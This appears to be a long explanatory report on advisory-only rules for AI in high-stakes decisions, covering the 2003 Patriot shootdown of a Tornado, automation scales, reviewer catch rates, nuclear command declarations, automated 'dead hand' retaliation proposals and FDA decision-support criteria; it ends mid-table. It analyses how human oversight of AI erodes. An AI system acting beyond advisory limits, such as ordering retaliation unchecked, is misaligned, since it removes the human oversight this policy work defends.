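# Advisory-Only AI in High-Stakes Decisions: The Rule, How It Erodes, and What Preserves It

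## What an advisory-only rule requires and how to test whether it holds

An advisory-only rule allows an artificial intelligence (AI) system to inform or recommend but requires a person to decide and act. Legislators, regulators and engineers have written or proposed such rules for nuclear command, medical software, aviation and critical infrastructure. These rules are one kind of human-oversight duty. Such duties also include Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove.

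The US Department of Defense claims to follow such a rule for lethal force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." At the time, the US was fighting a war with Iran in which AI tools flagged potential targets for commanders. US law makes commanders responsible for those decisions, but *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law sets no explicit limits on where in targeting they may use AI.

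A human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person authorises it, and "on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself and the person can only intervene. An advisory-only rule requires a human in the loop, but it also requires that person to make the decision, not just authorise it. An older case from Iraq shows how much authorising an action can differ from deciding on it.

### A Patriot battery in 2003

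Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the official accident summary quoted by The Register (2004), the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

The Patriot's software sorted radar tracks by fixed criteria and was not AI in today's sense, but as in an advisory-only system, the computer classified and people decided whether to fire. According to The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They followed the correct procedures, including an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's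 destruction. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary.

Formally, the crew decided to fire. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had acted in perceived self-defence and within the existing rules, and that it blamed the misidentification on a failed transponder on the Tornado. The British inquiry identified a wider range of causes, and Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single one was to blame. The inquiry's board found the classification criteria too loose for the known Iraqi threat and also faulted the rules of engagement. It noted that Patriot crews are trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A US defence task force reached a similar view, writing that the "operating protocol was largely automatic"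 (quoted in MIT Technology Review).

So a person had the authority not to fire, but nearly all the information that person had supported firing. This is de facto control, in which a system's output settles the decision although a person formally makes it. The British board added that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. With a little more time, the crew might have let it land, even with no better judgement.

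### Containment and its hidden premise

An advisory-only rule is attractive mainly because it limits the harm a system's faults can do. If a system can only produce output, a fault in it can do no harm unless a person acts on that output. The argument applies even when the system is unreliable and poorly understood, which is why people adopt the rule for such systems.

An advisory-only rule protects against a faulty system only if the person reviewing its recommendations would notice a bad one and refuse it. If the reviewer approves everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

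Gaube and colleagues break this premise into parts. An overseer must have the relevant information, detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able to act, which requires authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. The Patriot crew had the authority but lacked any information that distinguished a friendly jet from a missile. Gaube and colleagues write that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A lack of time alone can defeat the premise. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

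The containment argument also doesn't cover a warning system that fails to warn, because even a careful reviewer has no output to reject. If people have stopped looking for problems themselves, the missed warning leads to harm, and the requirement that a person approve every action never applies.

### Four stages and ten levels

"Advisory" is an imprecise word, and engineers have long had more precise terms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale is paraphrased below.

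| Level | What the computer does | Where that leaves the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Chooses among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Takes it or finds another |
| 5 | Carries out its one option if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time | On the loop |
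| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Must ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | May never learn |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Has no part |

An advisory-only rule excludes level 6 and above, but the person's role still varies widely across the remaining levels, from having to compare the options at level 2 to approving with one click at level 5. Whether level 5 is advisory depends on whether clicking "approve" counts as acting. A rule that doesn't settle this leaves room for a system that does everything except click "approve".

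The Patriot missile system is a borderline case. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a semi-automatic mode, in which the system queries and the crew responds, and an automatic mode, in which it engages without crew input. According to the slides, the semi-automatic mode is slower but leaves more of the thinking to people.

A single scale of automation can't show which parts of a decision a system helps with. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In military targeting, a system might collect satellite images (gathering), mark some objects in them as likely launchers (analysis) and rank those for attack (choice), while only people fire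 the weapon.

The Tornado case suggests that a system confined to gathering and analysis is not safely advisory, even though it recommends nothing. The fatal error was an analytical one, a wrong label on a radar track, and the self-defence rules and the crew's training had already tied that label to a response. When an organisation decides in advance what to do about each classification, whatever produces the classification has most of the control over the response. A display that only shows data can have similar control if it leaves out data that would have changed someone's mind.

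According to an undated lecture hosted by NASA, more automation also brings greater benefit when it works and greater trouble when it fails, because people lose their grasp of the situation. The lecture's proposed remedy is to make the system's workings more transparent. Parasuraman and colleagues had already made the underlying point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A reviewer at level 5, for example, does a different job from someone who decides unaided.

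Critics of the levels object that the scale has no place for arrangements in which more automation leaves people with more control. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took it. The scale also has a simpler limitation for judging an advisory-only rule, because a level describes what the system permits the person to do, not what the person actually does.

### Ways of going wrong with advice

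Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and to look less for other evidence. It produces commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose because the software displayed it makes a commission error. The opposite failure is under-use, in which people ignore or reject advice that would have improved the decision.

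These terms describe behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, the attitude that may lie behind it. Someone who distrusts a system may still follow it to save time, so a survey in which reviewers say they remain sceptical is poor evidence that they would refuse a bad recommendation.

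Two numbers describe the behaviour better. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the human reviewer rejects. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects.

Auditors more often have a third number, the rate at which reviewers agree with the system, which is easy to misread. Reviewers should usually follow a good adviser, so accepting 95 per cent of its recommendations does not by itself show rubber-stamping. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 50, and so agrees with the system 95 per cent of the time while making no mistakes. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random has the same agreement rate, but on average catches only two or three of the wrong recommendations and rejects 47 or 48 good ones.

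Total agreement is more suspicious, since a person who never disagrees with the system can't be catching its errors, though it may have made none in that period. De facto control depends on what the person would have done if the advice had been wrong, and an agreement rate can't show that unless somebody also knows which recommendations were wrong.

### When review improves the average

For a yes-or-no decision the effect of review takes one line of algebra. Let *e* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The final decision is wrong in two cases: the advice was wrong and the reviewer let it through, or the advice was right and the reviewer rejected it. Adding the two gives

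joint error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system errs in 5 per cent of cases, and that its reviewer catches 40 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of its correct advice. The reviewer misses errors in 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 of all cases and introduces new ones in 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The combined error rate is 0.049, barely better than the system's 0.05 without review.

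If the system improves so that it errs 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer stays the same, the joint error is 0.006 + 0.0198, or about 0.026. That is lower than before, but more than two and a half times the error rate of the system alone. The reviewer, though no worse, now has fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to spoil.

Review helps on average when the joint error is below *e*, which simplifies to

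*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The reviewer must catch more errors than they introduce. This means the ratio of catch rate to false override rate has to exceed the odds that the advice is right, which are 19 to 1 at a 5 per cent error rate and 99 to 1 at 1 per cent. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 20, which is just high enough in the first case and far too low in the second. This is one source of the pressure to remove the reviewer as systems improve.

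Telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't reliably fix this. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person collects cues until the evidence seems strong enough to step in. Reviewers who step in on weaker evidence catch more of the AI's errors, but they also override more of its correct advice. To tell the two apart more reliably, they need better evidence or more skill in reading it.

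The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of choosing among ten drugs, for example. It also compares the person and system together only with the system alone. Gaube and colleagues reserve "synergy" for a harder standard, that the two together do better than either would alone.

### Why containment is a different test

The comparison so far counts all mistakes equally, but for containment some mistakes matter more than others. Suppose wrongly approving a recommendation does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, and count the harm from one wrong rejection as one unit. Acting unreviewed on the advice of the 1 per cent system above then causes an average of 10 units of harm per decision. Adding the mediocre reviewer reduces this to about 6. The reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes but cuts the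 expected harm by about 40 per cent. Removing reviewers can therefore make decisions less safe even when it makes them more accurate.

Refusal is not always the safe choice. If the track over Kuwait had been a real anti-radiation missile, holding fire could have killed the Patriot crew. When wrongly approving and wrongly refusing can both be disastrous, a reviewer who leans towards "no" reduces one risk but increases the other.

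Even a cost-weighted average can hide whether a reviewer catches the catastrophic errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and one of those 100 would be catastrophic. One reviewer catches 40 ordinary errors but misses the catastrophic one, while another catches 39 ordinary errors and the catastrophic one. Both have a catch rate of 40 per cent and, if they wrongly override equally often, the same joint error, but only the second has contained the system. Containment depends on the catch rate for the rare disastrous error. The general catch rate is a weak guide to this, because a disastrous recommendation may be so absurd that anyone would stop it or entirely plausible, like a missile symbol on a radar screen in wartime.

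Ordinary operating records seldom contain enough dangerously wrong recommendations to measure how often reviewers catch them. The direct method is to give reviewers such recommendations on purpose, in a simulator or under safeguards, and count how many they refuse. To show with 95 per cent confidence that reviewers catch at least 90 per cent of these errors, a tester must plant about 30 and see reviewers catch every one. Showing a catch rate of at least 99 per cent takes about 300, again with none missed. The result holds only for similar errors reviewed under similar time pressure, by people who were not expecting a test that day.

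## The advisory rule in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond, and carry orders to the forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired general who led the Pentagon's first operational AI programme. A president might have days to decide, or only minutes if the plan is to launch before incoming missiles land.

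Three possible jobs for AI help show what an advisory-only rule would allow here. In warning analysis, software combines satellite and radar data to assess whether missiles are coming. In option ranking, it sorts possible responses from best to worst. In order transmission, it checks that a launch order is genuine and passes it to the crews.

Nuclear engineers are wary of components they can't verify, because testing alone can't prove that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, cite a benchmark that US regulators had set for civilian reactors by 1986: less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Confirming that from experience would take about three million reactor-years without a release. Engineers therefore rely on knowing how each part works and on layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.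 US missile warning similarly requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm a possible attack (Depp and Scharre, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*).

A large neural network makes both kinds of assurance harder. Its designers can't fully trace how it reaches an output, and if it processes both satellite and radar data, a single fault can corrupt both. In the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang warn that excessive complexity creates failures nobody can predict. They want the US to modernise NC3 by reproducing the old systems' tasks and layers of human oversight, without adding software functions. An advisory-only rule is a compromise between that position and wide adoption. It allows AI to help people understand a crisis but excludes it from functions whose failure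 could itself launch a weapon.

### What governments have promised

Seven nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, but their wordings differ considerably. The table draws on quotations in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) and on the U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence authorization act. Governments have not agreed on guidelines for how militaries may use AI in nuclear operations, so the last three columns are interpretations of each text's plain wording.

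| Statement | Key words | Warning analysis by AI | Option ranking by AI | Order transmission by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French working paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | With human control, if critical | With human control, if critical | With human control, if critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same range of actions | With a person in the loop, if critical | With a person in the loop, if critical | With a person in the loop, if critical |
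| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once a person has decided |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Allowed | Allowed | Only with human action, and without weakening checks on orders |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Allowed | Allowed | Under human control |
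| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once a person has decided |
| US report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | With a person in the loop | With a person in the loop | With a person in the loop |
| Russia, report to the same review | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Allowed if not decisive | Allowed if not decisive | Allowed if not decisive |
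| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Allowed | Allowed while control stays meaningful | Allowed once a person has decided |

The two wordings differ mainly in how early they require a human, because "informing" a decision includes the advice that leads up to it, while "the decision to use" covers only the last act. Under the Biden-Xi wording, software could interpret the warning, pick a response and present it to a leader, who would only have to press an "approve" button. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the software could easily control the decision in practice.

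The wider wording also leaves a gap because it doesn't specify which actions are "critical". Depp and Scharre ask whether these are only the actions immediately around the president or also include work further down the chain. They also ask whether it would be acceptable for a person to deliver an algorithm's recommendation to carry out a nuclear attack. The wording excludes very little if delivering the message counts as human involvement. Requiring that person to understand the data and reach a separate judgement would remove much of the speed that makes AI attractive.

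"In the loop" is also hard to apply to advice. The Defense Department's 2012 definition, quoted by the Arms Control Association, describes weapons that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person can authorise a strike, but it is much less clear what authorising an analysis would involve. The human role has also historically been larger than giving approval. Klare and Liang note that the people in the loop verified and analysed the information from NC3 systems and handled technical problems, as well as making the launch decision.

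The 2026 US report kept "informing and executing" but dropped "all actions critical to". This could widen the promise of human involvement, since it is no longer limited to critical actions. It could also narrow the promise, since one person somewhere in the process might now be enough, whereas the 2022 text required one for every critical action. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as reaffirming the old policy.

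Section 1638 is close to the reverse of a rule about advice. It lists early-warning networks and planning among the areas where AI offers opportunities. Its protection applies at the other end of the process, where AI should not compromise the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities or the human actions that carry out a president's decision. On this wording, software may help choose a target but may not by itself turn that choice into a launch. The section is a statement of policy and contains no prohibition or penalty.

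Russia's phrase covers everything to do with nuclear weapons but allows AI any role except the decisive one. Russia has also opposed using "meaningful human control", the phrase in Pakistan's statement, in international agreements, arguing that it lacks a clear legal definition. China's white paper adds that people must take "ultimate responsibility", which a leader can do without checking anything. India's "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" might include raising alert levels or moving warheads as well as firing them. Pakistan, like the US, Britain and France, endorsed a 2024 summit document containing the "informing and executing" language, so its position may be stricter than its own phrase suggests.

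Some of these texts are weaker evidence of an AI policy than they seem. Shanahan points out that the 2022 working paper never mentions AI. He adds that a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan note that there is no simple way to verify any of the promises.

Diplomacy in 2026 has not closed these gaps. After President Trump met Xi in September, China's account of the meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* in War on the Rocks. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms-control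 commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

### The launch ban before Congress

A US Senate bill would go further than Section 1638. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects military skills.

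The committee did not adopt a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. The draft therefore turns the principle into a prohibition only for the final decision. AI could still legally analyze warnings and rank options, and apparently transmit orders, since transmission happens after the decision. The draft would also allow software to select and aim three strikes, as long as the president was free to choose among them.

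A targeting ban would cover more of the advisory stage, but it would be harder to write. The US military already uses AI to process satellite images and drone video. Drafters would have to decide whether AI has taken part in nuclear targeting if an analyst uses such software to find a missile base and a planner later puts that base on a nuclear target list.

The draft had not become law by the end of November. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. The version the House committee approved was less detailed and more deferential, and mostly told the Pentagon to update its own directive. On 28 November Congress was still negotiating a final text (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal.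 Who's Checking the Strategy?*). The bill lapses in January if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

Depp and Scharre favour a statute governing nuclear use because a later administration could drop a policy more easily. They note that Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

### The case for AI as decision support

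Warning systems collect more satellite and radar data than analysts can easily process in a crisis. If software sorts the data faster, leaders have more of the available minutes to think. US commanders have not asked to hand over the launch decision to AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, but that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

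Software might also prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program, which Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with known ones, or look for odd patterns that suggest a broken sensor. These benefits are realistic because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Refusing such software also carries risk. Shanahan, who is mostly worried about AI in this field, thinks habitually dismissing what machines contribute could be just as calamitous as trusting them too much.

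As Agahi argues, deciding whether a detected launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the US had fired several intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly reported a malfunction. The number of missiles seemed suspiciously small, and the ground radars had not picked them up.

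Petrov is the standard example of why a person belongs in the loop, but he had a second source of evidence that disagreed with the first, which the Patriot crew in 2003 lacked. Software that merged satellite and radar data might have helped him by pointing out the conflict, or it might equally have hidden it by showing a single high-confidence label. Much depends on what the display shows. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm trained to recognise a missile being fuelled. If its output reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that goes beyond what the algorithm detected.

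Accounts differ on how much AI is already used in NC3. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, reports that "simpler forms of AI" are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. These accounts may differ partly over what counts as AI. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on NC3 cybersecurity continued.

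### Making the person in the loop matter

Shanahan's main objection to relying on a person at the end of the process is that intelligence analysis can shape a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Suppose a language model summarises intercepted messages for an ordinary military assessment, and a nuclear planner later uses that assessment. The president may then make a decision without anyone in the room knowing that AI has shaped it. Shanahan wants governments to map these indirect routes. At a minimum, he would require analysts to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options.

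With disclosure, a leader knows to be careful but not which sentence is wrong. Klare and Liang also propose a structural barrier. Nuclear powers would keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and a person would have to translate the output of the first into input for the second, so a corrupted warning could not flow straight into a launch system. The barrier prevents automatic accidents, but it stops a persuasive false warning only if that person has another way to check it.

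Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of using two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, as a counterpart to the two kinds of sensor. Comparing their outputs could expose a fault in one system. This would help less if both had learned from similar simulations, and there is no real data on nuclear attacks between modern arsenals to train them on.

Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep a person in the loop gives "little more than an illusion of safety" unless a state also keeps the probability of an accidental launch below a fixed limit, for example 1 in 10 million per year. To check whether a state meets this limit, analysts would start from a possible fault, such as a false threat report from an AI system, and estimate the chance that each later safeguard fails to stop it.

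Suppose, with invented numbers, that one false report arises each year. Other sensors fail to correct 1 in 1,000 such reports, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on 1 in 100 of those that reach them. The expected rate of accidental launch is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million per year, which is exactly the limit. If operators come to trust the system and miss half of the false reports, the rate rises to 1 in 200,000 per year, 50 times the limit, even though no one has been removed from the process.

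The calculation shows what the declarations leave out, but the real numbers would be very hard to find. Each must measure how well a safeguard works after the earlier ones have failed, and a false alarm that has fooled the sensors is probably more convincing than most. Saltini and Pan concede that these techniques deal poorly with human and organisational factors, so they would keep layered safeguards. If the risk proves impossible to quantify, they say, the attempt will at least have shown that promises of human control are inadequate. But it would not provide a replacement for those promises. A ban on automated launch is at least simple to state, while a secret risk estimate would be at least as hard for a rival to check as a promise.

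The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a way to get some of the missing numbers. Under its risk-assessment framework, the Pentagon would test AI systems with their operators in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also simulate attacks on the software. If they planted false warnings in these trials, they could measure how often operators caught them, which none of the declarations requires.

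Testing before deployment isn't enough, because the software and people's habits both change. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are periodic, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. Past reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI may make both assumptions false. The organisation also doubts that human control means much when AI has shortened decision times so much that people must rely on it to keep up.

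A government can conduct such reviews alone. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an Arms Control Association feature in the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues for cooperative security agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards. In July, the Association had found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to do that.

### The argument for automated retaliation

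A small minority of analysts would make an exception to the advisory-only rule for retaliation. In the best-known proposal, from 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested an AI-based American system that would detect an attack and order a response chosen in advance. They reasoned that faster and stealthier missiles may leave a president too little time to decide, or kill the president first. An enemy who believed this might be tempted to strike, and they argued that certain retaliation would remove the temptation.

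The idea has a Soviet precedent in Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". According to reports described by Depp and Scharre, someone must first activate the system. If its sensors then detect a nuclear attack, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty. Russian officials said in 2018 that they had improved the system.

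Perimeter was meant to make leaders less hasty, since they could wait out an uncertain warning knowing that retaliation would still follow if the attack was real. Some of the declarations exclude so little that they would permit such a system. Perimeter as reported would satisfy a promise of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", because an officer still makes the final decision. But that officer would be acting on the system's conclusion that an attack had happened and the leadership was dead, with little means of checking either.

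Depp and Scharre answer that such a system makes accidental nuclear war more likely, and that the US can meet the new threats more safely by strengthening its ability to strike back after an attack. If enough submarines and missiles survive, a president does not have to decide whether to retaliate before the first warheads land. They think current US policy appears to prohibit a dead hand, but they want an explicit commitment never to build one.

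Weapons that survive an attack don't fully protect against decapitation, because someone with the authority to use them must also survive and be able to get orders to them. The safer remedy is a line of succession with communications that can withstand an attack. Continuity of government is already among the missions of the wider US leadership command system. Automation would meet the same need, but it would remove the chance to recognise a false alarm. A sensor fault combined with a communications failure could produce the same signals as a destroyed capital.

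## The US medical rule: software a clinician can independently review

Governments have promised human control of nuclear weapons however good the software becomes, but US medical law allows software to direct a treatment. Such software counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Software that only advises a health professional can avoid that regulation if the professional can check the advice independently.

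The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016 and removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Four have little to do with advice: software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, electronic patient records, and storing or displaying test results. The fifth is some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) describes these exclusions as Congress's attempt to end confusion about the FDA's powers by expressly taking some away. Industry lobbyists were "delighted", according to Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*.

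### The four criteria

Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four criteria in the Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them.

Software fails the first criterion if it acquires, processes or analyses a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a "pattern", meaning repeated measurements from a sensor. Programs that interpret X-rays, heart tracings or gene sequences therefore fail. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a medical image for a human reader, stays regulated even if a radiologist could easily check the marks. Software can use a single glucose result from a laboratory, but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

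Under the second criterion, the software must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines. FDA wants "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to the patient's care. That excludes a heart-risk calculator that uses genetic variants with no established link to heart disease. A radiologist's written report qualifies, and so does a summary of what a regulated image-reading program found, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present". Exempt software can therefore base its advice on that program's findings, and a doctor who reviews the advice may never look at the image.

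The third criterion requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their carers does not meet it. FDA also excludes software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or that replaces the professional's judgement. Software that lists possible treatments passes, even if it ranks them.

The fourth criterion, independent review, requires software to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. This part of the Act is the closest to an advisory-only rule because it concerns whether the professional can form a judgement as well as who signs the prescription.

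### What the clinician should be able to see

To meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the user:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, with instructions for obtaining it and standards for its quality
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including their general approach, the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
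- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or corrupted data

These disclosures give a doctor specific reasons to doubt a recommendation. If the developers tested a tool on few elderly patients, a doctor can give its advice less weight for an 85-year-old. If the software shows that a kidney test was missing, the doctor can order one before prescribing. FDA warns against overloading users with information, so developers should put the most useful information first and make the rest available. Developers may use other methods that also let doctors review recommendations independently, but some may need to run usability tests to check that their methods do this.

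FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it says increases when a decision is urgent because the user lacks time to consider other information. It cites a 2004 aerospace-conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. FDA therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the independent-review criterion, even if its documentation is excellent. A clinician with a minute to act would, much like the Patriot crew, have little time to check the software's output against other information.

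The disclosures help less with omission errors. For instance, a program that warns of dangerous drug combinations can be exempt, but if it misses one, the doctor has no recommendation to review. A notice that the patient's medication list was incomplete might prompt a check, but only if the software detected the gap.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

A 2019 draft of the guidance distinguished software that "drives" a patient's care from software that "informs" it. FDA dropped that test in its first final guidance, in September 2022, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022). Under the new reading, software failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment or supported time-critical decisions. A risk score also counted as a specific output. FDA wrote that people who see a single answer are more likely to accept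 it without considering other information than people who see a list of options, according to Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), which despite its title is a transcript of the 2022 document.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about single answers, though FDA still says they fail the third criterion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency will use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so FDA could change its policy without a new law.

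On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the 2022 policy limited the exemption to software at about levels 2 and 3, where the computer lists options or narrows them. The 2026 policy also tolerates some software at level 4, where the computer recommends a single option.

FDA does not define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Someone has to judge that no other option is reasonable, and the clinician may need to catch a mistake in that judgement. Another of FDA's examples is a diagnostic tool that shows several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the tool wrongly rules out the true diagnosis, the doctor will not see it on the screen, though a longer list might have reminded them of it. The 2026 guidance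 keeps FDA's definition of automation bias but drops the 2022 warning about single answers, without explaining why.

FDA also moved time-critical use from the third criterion to the fourth. The guidance of 6 January made this change, and the reissue of 29 January removed leftover references to the old position. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation, confirm that urgency still counts against exemption. A sepsis alarm was a device under the old guidance and remains one, but the move strengthens FDA's legal argument. The third criterion is about giving recommendations, and urgency is hard to justify as a reason for failing it because urgent advice is still advice. Under the fourth, FDA can much more easily argue that software has not enabled a review if the user has no time to carry one out.

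### One treatment recommender, changed step by step

FDA describes cancer-treatment software that meets the rule. The software takes a patient's diagnosis and demographics from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives the doctor a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs. It explains how the developers selected the studies, provides the full reports, and summarises the strength of each study. The doctor can also see the basis for the ranking, the studies that best match the patient, and the drugs' warnings. The decision is not urgent, and FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to assess the studies.

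Small changes to this product alter its legal status:

| Version of the product | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list with full disclosure | Exempt | Meets all four criteria |
| One drug, when only one is clinically appropriate | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements | Specific output, covered by enforcement discretion |
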